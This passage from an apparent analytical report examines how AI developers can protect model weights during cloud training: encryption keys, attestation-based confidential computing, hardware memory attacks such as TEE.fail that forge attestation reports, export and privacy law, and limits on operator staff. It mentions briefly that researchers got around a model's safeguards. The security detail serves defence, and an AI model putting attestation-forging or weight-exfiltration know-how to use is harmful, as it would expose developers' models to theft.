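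Suppose an intruder on a training server starts copying at two in the morning over the slower link, and the developer's staff notice and withdraw the wrapping key ten minutes later. On AWS, this does not immediately affect a volume that is already attached, because the card keeps using the data key it holds. The copy would still finish at 2.27. To stop it, the staff would have to cut the server's network connection or shut the server down. Withdrawing the key after the copy finishes would not make the stolen file unreadable, because the copy is unencrypted.

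### What withdrawing the key achieves

Withdrawing the key protects the data from anyone who has only the encrypted version. The key service can no longer unwrap the data key, so any later attempt to attach the volume fails. A thief who copied the encrypted file and the wrapped data key, but never got into a running server, has no known way to decrypt the file.

A customer-held key is most useful for protecting data that outlasts the training run, such as old checkpoints, backups and drives returned under warranty. If the developer permanently destroys the wrapping key, all the encrypted copies become unreadable at once, including those it has forgotten about. This is called crypto-shredding. If OpenAI had encrypted its checkpoints under its own key, it could enforce much of CoreWeave's "zero retention" promise itself by destroying that key, without having to witness the drives being wiped.

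Crypto-shredding fails if a readable copy of a data key survives. Some AWS services briefly cache data keys, which keep working until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. An insider who copied a data key from a machine's memory could also still open the files it encrypts. Crypto-shredding doesn't protect data that the developer never encrypted, such as temporary files on a server's local drives.

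### When the key store fails

A developer that controls the encryption key can lock out its cloud operator, but it can also lose access to its own data. AWS promises that keys in its standard service will be available 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows for about five minutes of failure a year. It makes no such promise for external key stores, and it cannot repair the part of the connection that runs outside its network. If the customer permanently loses the external key, it cannot recover anything encrypted under it.

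An outage at the key store might go unnoticed at first during a training run, because servers that have already attached their storage keep reading and writing. But after a serious hardware failure, the training program has to restart from a checkpoint. If a replacement server needs to attach an encrypted volume while the key store is down, the attachment fails and the run stops. With 50,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each, every hour of waiting would cost $100,000.

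The developer can reduce this risk by running several key managers that share the same keys, though each one is another device to guard. Each key manager must also respond quickly. AWS recommends a round trip of no more than 35 milliseconds between its key service and the customer's key manager. It considers external key stores suitable for encrypting disk volumes but warns against using them for high-volume operations on its main file storage service. A large cluster may write a checkpoint as thousands of files at once, and a separate key request for each file could overwhelm the key manager.

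On bare metal, the developer can handle checkpoint encryption itself instead of using the operator's key service. The training program generates one data key for the whole checkpoint and encrypts each piece in the server's memory before sending it to storage. The wrapping key, which encrypts the data key, stays on the developer's premises. The operator's storage staff never see a readable file, and each checkpoint needs only one wrapping operation, even when the cluster is busy. This is probably the best use of a customer-held key in frontier training. However, the data key and the weights still have to be in the memory of a server in the operator's building.

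### Why training needs readable weights

The weights have to be readable because training does arithmetic on them. At each step, the program calculates the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if a given weight were slightly larger. It multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the weight. If the weight is 0.50, the gradient 0.20 and the step size 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. Ordinary encryption turns 0.50 into apparently random bits, and subtracting 0.02 from those bits produces nonsense. Calculating the gradient also requires readable weights, because the chips must multiply the training data by them, layer after layer.

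Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it can slow a calculation by a factor of thousands or more. Even at a factor of one thousand, a three-month training run would take 250 years.

Every checkpoint therefore starts as a readable copy in the cluster, and the developer or the operator then encrypts it. Confidential computing limits where the weights are readable to a protected part of the processor, and a developer can set its key manager to release keys only to machines that prove which software they are running. The weights are still readable inside the chip, so how far this keeps the operator out depends on the hardware.

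### The European board's two answers

After the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, European privacy regulators had to decide how much protection a customer-held key provides. The ruling requires a company that sends personal data outside Europe to check whether the destination's surveillance laws undermine the protection that EU law requires. If they do, the company must add effective safeguards or stop sending the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, worked through examples in Recommendations 01/2020. The final version (EDPB, 2021) reaches opposite conclusions about customer-held keys for storage and for processing.

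In Use Case 1, the storage example, a company keeps backups with a foreign hosting provider that never needs to read them. The EDPB accepts encryption as an effective safeguard if the company encrypts the data before sending it and the keys remain solely with the company or with someone it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. The encryption must also be sound, correctly implemented and strong enough to last as long as the data needs to stay secret, since an intelligence service may store the encrypted data and try to decrypt it later.

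A checkpoint that the developer encrypts in its own software fits this example well. The usual kind of external key management fits less well because, although the wrapping key is outside the cloud, the operator receives the data in readable form. The operator's hardware then encrypts the data with a data key, which it holds while the volume is attached.

Use Case 6 covers cloud processing where the provider needs readable data to do its job and the authorities in its country have powers that go beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" that would solve this problem. It added that encrypting the data in transit and in storage is not enough if the provider has the keys. It also noted that US providers covered by section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may have to hand over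 keys as well as data.

The EDPB's technical reasoning also applies to an AI developer protecting trade secrets from thieves, because a thief who controls the operator's machines can read whatever those machines can read. The EDPB, however, was writing about personal data and governments with legal powers, and its conclusion about processing applies only where the foreign law is a problem in practice. It left open the possibility that new technology could achieve the same purpose without readable access. In Use Case 5, it also accepted splitting data among independent providers in different countries, each processing a fragment that reveals nothing by itself. For frontier training, those providers would have to exchange data across borders throughout an enormous calculation, which is impractical for now.

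### Encrypted data and US export law

US export rules make a similar distinction. The State Department controls defence-related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls most other sensitive technology and software. Sending controlled data to a foreign server normally counts as an export and may need a licence. Both agencies make an exception for data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient.

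The State Department's exception is in the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. It covers "sending, taking, or storing" unclassified technical data under end-to-end encryption of a specified strength, provided that nobody intentionally sends the data to an embargoed country or stores it there. End-to-end encryption means that the data stays encrypted between the originator and the intended recipient, or between the security boundaries of their networks, and that no third party receives the means of decryption. The originator and the recipient can be the same person, so a company may store an encrypted backup abroad for its own use. The Commerce Department's equivalent, in BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, defines end-to-end encryption in nearly the same words.

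When the State Department introduced its version, some companies asked it to let intermediate systems decrypt data briefly, for example to check for viruses. Others asked for protection from liability if their cloud provider had promised by contract to keep the data out of prohibited countries. The department refused both requests in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019). It also warned that if an unauthorised person decrypts the data, the original transmission counts as an export. The customer therefore bears part of the risk that its provider misbehaves, whatever the contract says.

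A US developer that encrypts a checkpoint itself, keeps the key and stores the file in Norway, for example, would probably fall within the exception. Ordinary cloud training there would not, because the exception covers sending, taking and storing but does not mention computing, and a training cluster has to decrypt the weights to work on them. If the operator's key service unwraps the data key, the operator has also received the means of decryption. External key management does not change this, because the data key still goes to the operator's host. On bare metal, a developer could argue that it has given the key to nobody and that the rented servers are within its own security boundary. The text does not settle whether that boundary can include machines in another company's building, so a cautious developer would ask the agency first.

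A developer that trains in the United States usually doesn't need the exception, because a transfer between US persons within the country is not an export. But BIS treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, so it matters whether foreign persons work on the machines.

For now these rules affect few model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a control specifically on the weights of advanced AI models, but the government later said it would not enforce the rule. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 formally removed that control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Weights could still fall under other controls, for instance if a developer trained a model for a weapons programme on restricted technical data.

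The November rule also restricts the supply of large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to earlier BIS guidance, under which renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. The restriction depends on who rents the chips, regardless of who holds the keys to the weights.

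## Can the hardware itself keep the operator out?

Training needs readable weights, but the operator does not necessarily have to be able to read them. Confidential computing uses the processor to encrypt and isolate a program's data while the program runs, so that whoever administers the server sees only encrypted memory. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a report of which software is running, and a developer can withhold the decryption key if the report looks wrong. AWS instead removes the staff login in its Nitro System. Both approaches make theft over the network much harder, but they offer less protection against a person who can open the server.

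### From sealed machine to released key

A confidential training server has to protect both the main processor and the GPUs, the AI chips that do most of the arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server of this kind with Intel processors and eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper that Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, explains how to tie the release of a key to attestation. The white paper covers only inference, but for a training checkpoint the sequence would be much the same:

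1. The developer builds the software image that will run on the server, audits it and records its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. The operator's server starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host operating system never hold. Intel's version of this feature is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.
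3. The GPUs start in confidential mode and agree on session keys with the virtual machine. From then on, the system encrypts whatever passes between the processor and a GPU, or between one GPU and another.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, and the GPUs sign reports on their own state. Anyone can trace these signatures back to a root key that belongs to the chip maker.
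5. The developer's key server, on its own premises, checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the recorded one. If everything matches, it sends the data key in a form that only that virtual machine can open.

The virtual machine then decrypts the checkpoint inside its protected memory and encrypts each new checkpoint before it leaves. This closes the main gap in external key management, where the readable data key ends up on hardware that the operator controls. It also gives the developer a better basis for refusing a request, because the signature on an attestation report comes from a chip that another company made, whereas Google's reason codes come from Google's own systems.

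Attestation also creates work for the developer, because engineers change the training software many times during a months-long run and somebody has to approve the new measurement that each change produces. An employee who could approve measurements alone could approve an image that copies the weights out, so the developer would want at least two people to sign off. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to make the weights inaccessible even to itself, starting with the first stage of training. That would protect the weights from a disloyal employee, which none of the four contract terms does.

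Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a training run has slowed down. Nvidia disables detailed tracing and timing of the GPU in this mode because they could reveal what the protected program is doing.

### Whom the developer still has to trust

The developer no longer has to trust the operator's administrators, but it has to trust the chip makers more. Anyone who obtained a maker's root key could sign a convincing report for a machine with no protection. The chip also has to measure the software correctly, because the key server would accept a false measurement that carried a valid signature.

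Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the firmware and the chip designs. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. CacheWarp, in 2023, was the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. HyperTheft, in 2024, extracted model weights by observing encrypted data without decrypting it. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD's processors used a weak method to check the signatures on microcode, the lowest level of software inside the processor, so an attacker could load a malicious version.

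Makers can fix many such flaws with a firmware update, and the key server can reject any machine that reports old firmware. But the operator normally installs the firmware. If Intel announced a serious flaw in the middle of a run, a strict key server would reject every machine that restarted before the operator had updated it. The developer would have to wait or make an exception, and would be tempted to make the exception while a large cluster sat idle.

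The developer's own software needs scrutiny too. Attestation proves that the approved image is running, but the image may contain a bug that lets an intruder reach the readable weights.

### What the protection costs on one server

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same server, with and without the protection. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the measured slowdown is small, but they published the poor results along with the good ones. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

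| Work | Model | B200 GPUs | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | About 1.5% less output |
| Inference, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Inference, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | Dense model, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 13% more time |
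| Training, 8-bit numbers | Dense model, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training, mixture of experts | About 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% more time |

For inference, most of the avoidable slowdown comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU. Each task that the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command travels over an encrypted channel. In one test with a small model, generating one round of words took about 185 submissions, which added more than two milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can reduce this delay by bundling the submissions. With standard software, the GPU also sits idle while the processor copies the generated words from it, but a patch moves this copying into the background. With both changes, the slowdown on a single GPU fell below 1 per cent for most workloads.

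The loss also depends on the length of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14 per cent of its output on eight GPUs with answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 1 per cent with answers of 2,048 tokens. Before a model begins to write, the GPUs process the whole prompt and exchange a lot of encrypted data, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

Training cannot avoid the exchange in this way. GPUs that share a model must combine their results repeatedly during every step, and encryption slows the links between them by 10 to 18 per cent. The arithmetic inside each GPU hardly slows down. Asad and Grunseid put the overhead for training at 10 to 13 per cent, which omits their own 24 per cent result for 8-bit numbers. That result may be a poor guide, since the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even without protection, which suggests it was poorly tuned.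 But their explanation for the larger overhead is plausible. Lower precision is supposed to shorten the calculation, so the encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of each step. Developers who use 8-bit formats to save money should probably expect an overhead of more than 13 per cent.

Many developers can afford a 13 per cent penalty. Fifty thousand chips at $2 an hour each cost $216 million over 90 days, so the protection would add about $28 million if the figure for one server held for the whole cluster.

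An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimated a far greater slowdown. Training on four protected GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards. The paper studied data-parallel training, in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs have to add up their gradients so that every copy gets the same update.

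GPUs usually combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With *n* GPUs this takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. In each round, every GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece, so each GPU performs 4(*n* − 1) operations in total. GPT-2-XL's gradient is sent in 142 separate batches, so each of four GPUs performs 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per training step. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

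The B200 measurements are better evidence for current hardware. Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected multi-GPU training when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. They checked it against a single real H100, an earlier Nvidia chip, so the check could not cover the links between GPUs. The comparison isn't exact, because Asad and Grunseid divided each model among the GPUs instead of copying it to each one. The formula is still a useful warning, because the number of encryption operations grows with the number of GPUs in the ring, and a frontier cluster has tens of thousands of GPUs.

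### Beyond a single server

A cluster of 50,000 chips consists of 6,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and the servers have to exchange data throughout the run. Normally the network card reads from and writes to GPU memory directly. Confidential mode on the B200 system blocks this, because the network card is outside the protected environment. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and from there to the other GPU.

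That detour is slow because the encrypted path between the processor and a GPU carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. A single processor core does the encryption for each GPU, which limits the speed, and adding more cores does not help. Large clusters often give each GPU a network link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so a protected GPU could use about a fifth of its link at best. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a training run, which would depend on how much traffic passes between servers. Lee and colleagues also expected the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

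Checkpoints use the same path but are less of a problem. At 10 gigabytes a second, a B200 could transfer all 183 gigabytes of its usable memory in about 18 seconds, and the GPUs can do this in parallel.

A new standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting a network card or GPU join the protected environment directly. The processor, GPU and network card must all support it, and in the B200 system they did not yet. Nvidia markets its newer Vera Rubin racks as protecting all 72 GPUs in a rack, but a frontier run would still need to exchange data between hundreds of racks.

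The products customers can rent today are more modest. Microsoft's Azure offers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs, and Google announced confidential servers with H100s in May 2025. These are useful for serving a finished model or adjusting a small one. To protect a frontier run on B200 servers this way, a developer would have to give up most of the network speed, and no developer is publicly known to have done so.

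### A host that nobody can log in to

The Nitro System has no all-powerful administrator. AWS moved most of the operator's management software onto separate devices called Nitro Cards, which handle storage, networking and control. The customer's work runs on the main board, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. The remaining hypervisor is small and has no command line, and a security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes.

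AWS's engineers maintain the servers through a fixed set of commands, which the system checks and logs. AWS states that none of these commands can reach customer data. Liguori adds in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that there is no equivalent of the "root" user, the account with full control on most servers. If the commands can't fix a fault, an engineer cannot log in to investigate.

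NCC Group reviewed this design in early 2023 at AWS's request. Its report, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), examined seven claims and found that the design fully supported all of them. The claims cover staff access and AWS's assurance that hosts run only tested and signed software.

The reviewers relied mainly on interviews with senior Nitro engineers and on AWS's internal design documents. They did no practical testing and did not examine how AWS had implemented the individual components. The review also excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the firmware and software on those cards, and the physical security of the data centres, all of which must work correctly for the claims to hold on a real server. Redford and Kuan warned that they could not guarantee that the implementation matched the design, or that later changes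 would preserve its security. More than three years later, AWS (2026) makes the same claim of confidentiality for AI accelerators, which were outside the scope of NCC Group's review.

The review is still useful within its scope, because a design with a hidden emergency login would have failed it, and many operators have such logins. A developer comparing Nitro with an ordinary cloud server has good reason to prefer Nitro. AWS also lets customers verify their own software through attestation features called NitroTPM and Nitro Enclaves, but AWS designs the hardware that produces the attestation. With Intel and Nvidia, the company that signs the attestation report is at least separate from the company that runs the servers.

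A customer would need evidence that AWS had created or left open a way in to enforce the Nitro controls in the AWS Service Terms. The same terms make that evidence hard to collect, because Section 5.8 of the May 2026 version requires customers to waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers.

Putting the equipment in the customer's own building only partly keeps the operator out. With AWS Outposts, the customer guards the site but must admit AWS's designated staff for maintenance. This lets the customer watch the technicians at work, which is a real advantage, but the customer may not check the machine itself, because section 4.5 forbids the customer to open, modify or reverse engineer the equipment. Section 4.7 also withdraws any AWS commitment that depends on AWS controlling the physical security.

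AWS lets employees and contractors into its own data centres if they have a business need. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, cameras, at least two rounds of two-factor authentication and routine audits of the access records. It also states that drives which held customer data stay under AWS's control until the company has securely decommissioned them. This commitment is clearer than anything about failed drives in the main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. But all of these controls are AWS's own, and NCC Group did not assess them.

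### Reading memory with a cheap device

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on protected memory. It uses a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

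The weakness is that Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory deterministically (SC Media, 2025), so the same value in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key, and can use them to work out secrets such as the keys a program is using.

Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory had appeared a few weeks earlier. Battering RAM used a device costing about $50 and worked against SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older feature that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. WireTap broke SGX with equipment costing under $1,000. TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI developers because it affects the memory type and processor features that current GPU servers use.

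The most damaging result is that the researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that the makers still listed as trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false report that a machine is protected. The researchers also defeated Nvidia's protection this way, running work on a GPU outside any protected environment while passing Nvidia's attestation. They took the keys from the main processor and did not have to tap the GPU's own memory, which is inside the chip package and much harder to reach.

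For a developer, this undermines the last step of the sequence, in which the developer's key server checks whether to release the data key. The signatures would be valid and the measurement correct, so the server would send the key to a machine whose memory the attacker can read. The attacker could then use the key to decrypt the checkpoint without having to break its encryption.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside the threats their products are meant to resist. That is a reasonable engineering position, because stronger memory encryption would need extra storage and time for every read and write, and most customers worry more about hackers on the network than about technicians with probes.

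The position is harder to reconcile with how the industry sells confidential computing, as a way to use a cloud without trusting its operator. The operator owns the servers, employs or admits the technicians and decides who may open a machine. Confidential computing works well against the operator's remote administrators, or hackers who have taken over the operator's management software, but poorly against a dishonest operator, or one employee with access to the data hall and enough time alone with a server.

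According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND recommends a protected environment that also resists physical attacks for the two highest security levels. TDX and SEV-SNP do not appear to resist such attacks by themselves, so the building has to provide the physical protection.

### Making a forged report less useful

TEE.fail requires physical access to the server (SecurityWeek, 2025), which exposes the thief to cameras, door records and colleagues. The thief must also take the server out of service to fit the device, and the developer would see it disappear from the cluster and come back. But servers in a large cluster fail and return constantly, so one more restart would attract little attention.

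A developer can limit what a forged report achieves by having the key server accept only processors whose identities the developer recorded when the operator delivered the cluster. Keys stolen from machines elsewhere would then be useless, but this would not help if the thief attacked one of the recorded machines. A processor's identity also does not show where the machine is, so proving its location requires other methods.

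The developer can also limit how much of the model any one server can decrypt. Encrypting a whole checkpoint under one data key is convenient, but one server with a forged report would then obtain the key to the entire model. If each part of the checkpoint had its own data key, and the key server released each key only to the machine that needed that part, a forged report would expose only a fraction of the weights. The key server would have to track which machine holds which part and update its records whenever a spare server replaced a broken one. It could also flag a machine that kept requesting keys for new parts.

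None of these measures stops a person who can enter the server hall repeatedly. Keeping that person out depends on how the operator vets its technicians, whether they work in pairs, and who watches them.

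## Which limits on the provider's staff are lawful, and have they held?

A contract can restrict an operator's staff by citizenship, US-person status, residence, security clearance or location while working. These limits admit different groups, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose an engineer is a Chinese citizen with a US green card and no clearance, who lives in Virginia and spends two weeks a year in Shanghai. She would meet a US residence rule and a US-person rule, because export law counts citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees and asylees as US persons. She would fail a US citizenship rule or a clearance rule. A rule that staff must be in the United States while working would admit her for fifty weeks of the year and exclude her for the other two, but the operator could enforce it only if it knew she had left.

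| Limit | What it depends on | Who imposes it | Who can still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Nationality | Governments, for classified work; AWS plans it for its European cloud | A dual national whom another state can put under pressure |
| US-person status | Citizenship, permanent residence or protected status in the US | Export law; the Pentagon applies a similar test to sensitive unclassified data | A permanent resident who is still a citizen of a rival state |
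| Residence | Where the person lives | Operators of sovereign clouds | A foreign citizen who lives locally |
| Security clearance | A government's investigation of the person's background | Governments | Someone with a clean record who doesn't understand the machines |
| Location at the time of access | Where the person is when logging in | Operators and some government customers | A foreign citizen who travels to the right country |

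None of these limits tests whether a person can do the job or can judge someone else's work.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Defense Department uses several of these limits at once. Its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), writes the rules for companies that host the department's data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts that data into impact levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material, and level 6 covers classified material up to SECRET. A standard contract clause applies the guide to private companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022).

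At levels 4 and 5, anyone who works with the data must be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, quotes the rule as "No Foreign persons may have such access". Level 6 requires US citizenship and eligibility for classified access, according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a commentary on the latest edition by the compliance firm InfusionPoints. The engineer from Virginia could therefore have worked on level 5 data under the long-standing rule, but never on level 6 data.

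A private AI developer cannot simply order the staff limits used at level 6, because only a government can grant a clearance. InfusionPoints notes that clearances depend on government sponsorship and contracts that a cloud company does not control. A developer could choose an operator whose technicians already hold clearances for other work, or pay for private background checks, though private investigators can't see everything that government investigators can.

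### When letting someone look counts as an export

Under US export law, an American engineer in Texas who lets a foreign colleague read controlled source code on a screen has exported it to the colleague's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The two main agencies determine the destination country differently. The Commerce Department's BIS uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residence. For an engineer born an Iranian citizen who later became a Canadian citizen, BIS would consider only Canada, while the State Department would consider both Iran and Canada.

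The rule applies only if the foreign person learns something. A technician who replaces a sealed drive does not receive the technology on it unless they also connect the drive and read the files. An operator that lets foreign technicians handle hardware therefore needs evidence that they could not read the data on it. Encryption under the developer's own key would provide some of that evidence.

Few model weights currently fall under these rules, but on the afternoon of 12 June 2026 the US government put two models under export controls. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released three days earlier, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The directive expressly included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official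 confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor but complied with the order. It switched both models off for every customer because the order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. It also made a milder request of OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

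The directive concerned finished models, but its wording would cause problems if applied during a training run. "Any foreign national" could include an operator's foreign engineers if they were able to use the model or read its weights. It might also include permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons, because in ordinary speech a Chinese citizen with a green card is a foreign national. Anthropic did not give the government's definition in either of its two statements.

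A developer that received such an order while training on rented machines would have to find out within hours which of the operator's staff could reach the weights and what status each of them had. The main texts of CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta give neither customer a right to that information. The developer would also have to bar some of its own researchers from the model they were training. After the order was issued, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of people who use AI models.

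### Why a private customer can rarely ask for citizens only

US law usually forbids an operator from employing only citizens, although doing so would avoid most of these questions. Under section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, an employer with four or more workers may not dismiss or refuse to hire a protected person because of citizenship status. Citizens, nationals, refugees, asylees and most permanent residents are protected. An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General determines that it is essential for doing business with a government agency.

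A Pentagon contract can provide that exception, but a contract between two companies cannot. Suppose OpenAI asked CoreWeave to let only US citizens into the server halls, and CoreWeave then advertised technician jobs as "US citizens only". The advertisement would probably be unlawful, however good OpenAI's security reasons were. A permanent resident whom CoreWeave rejected could file a complaint with the Justice Department.

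Export law allows the release of controlled technology to any US person, a term it defines partly by reference to section 1324b's list of protected people. A company with controlled technology can therefore limit the work to US persons, but it cannot cite export rules as a reason to turn away green-card holders, although employers sometimes assume they can.

Section 1324b covers hiring, recruitment and dismissal but may not cover job assignments, so an operator might be able to hire without regard to citizenship and then assign only citizens to one customer's machines. This is legally safer at a large operator with many customers than at a dedicated site, where every job is on the same customer's cluster, so the assignment rule is in effect a hiring rule. Even at the large operator, a technician might still sue under section 1981 of title 42, a civil-rights law that many courts have applied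 to discrimination against non-citizens.

Excluding people from particular countries would be even riskier. A private employer that turned away green-card holders from China but accepted those from India would risk a claim of national-origin discrimination, which US law forbids separately. A developer takes less legal risk if it asks for US persons, background checks that apply to everyone, and a ban on working from abroad.

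### Residents now, EU citizens later

Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which guarantees the free movement of workers, bans discrimination by nationality between workers from the member states, except in some public-service jobs. The EU Court of Justice applied this ban to a private bank in 2000, so an operator in Frankfurt that hired only Germans to guard a developer's machines would need a strong justification. A rule that admits all EU citizens avoids that problem because it treats a Pole and a German alike.

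It may still cause difficulties with people from outside the EU. The EU's directives against racial and ethnic discrimination do not cover different treatment based on nationality as such, but a 2003 directive entitles non-EU citizens with long-term resident status to broadly equal treatment in access to jobs, subject to exceptions. German law determines how far a Brazilian who has lived in Germany for twenty years could rely on this directive against a private employer.

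The question matters for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud because AWS intends to eventually replace its EU-residence rule for staff with an EU-citizenship rule, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. The independent advisory board that oversees the cloud's compliance with its commitments is already made up of EU citizens.

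The citizenship rule would exclude some people who qualify under the residence rule today, such as an American engineer who lives in Berlin and has no EU passport. This would help a European ministry that worries about pressure from the US government, because a government has more power over its own citizens than over other people. It would help an AI developer that worries about theft less, because a thief can bribe an EU citizen as easily as a foreign resident. The narrower rule would also leave AWS with fewer people to recruit from in a field where experienced engineers are scarce.

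### Ten years of digital escorts

Microsoft's work for the Defense Department shows that an operator can formally comply with a staffing limit while people it excludes decide what is done on the machines. ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that engineers in China had helped maintain the department's cloud for nearly a decade, including systems with level 4 and 5 data.

The department's rule was awkward for Microsoft, which has large workforces in China, India and the EU. Indy Crowley, the manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the department raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. He rejected this because the extra labour would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. Microsoft instead took what Crowley called "the path of least resistance" and hired Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts",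 to carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

A session began when an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a support job. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket, and the two met on a Microsoft Teams call. The engineer briefly described the task, such as updating a firewall or searching logs for the cause of a fault, and sent over the commands. The escort pasted them into the federal system, often with little inspection. At Insight Global, one of the contractors that supplied escorts, a team of about 50 handled hundreds of these sessions each month.

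The escorts had clearances, but many could not tell what the commands did. In January 2025, Insight Global advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. It mainly required an active clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if someone ran a malicious script under the name "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". An escort working at the time was sure that a harmful update would be caught eventually, but not that it would be caught before it did damage.

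The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, had already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance workers be both cleared and technically qualified. That recommendation was meant for repairs in a restricted office, where the escort can at least see which cabinet the worker opens. An escort who pastes in unfamiliar code can see all of it but may still not know what it will do.

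Microsoft said in its defence that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. The company also had automated code reviews, logs and an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States checked requests. Erickson argued that the escorts provided a recording and a witness, and that a malicious engineer could disrupt only a limited set of systems. These safeguards would have been more useful for investigating an attack than for stopping one, unless the Lockbox reviewers understood the commands better than the escorts did. Microsoft declined to give specifics about how Lockbox worked.

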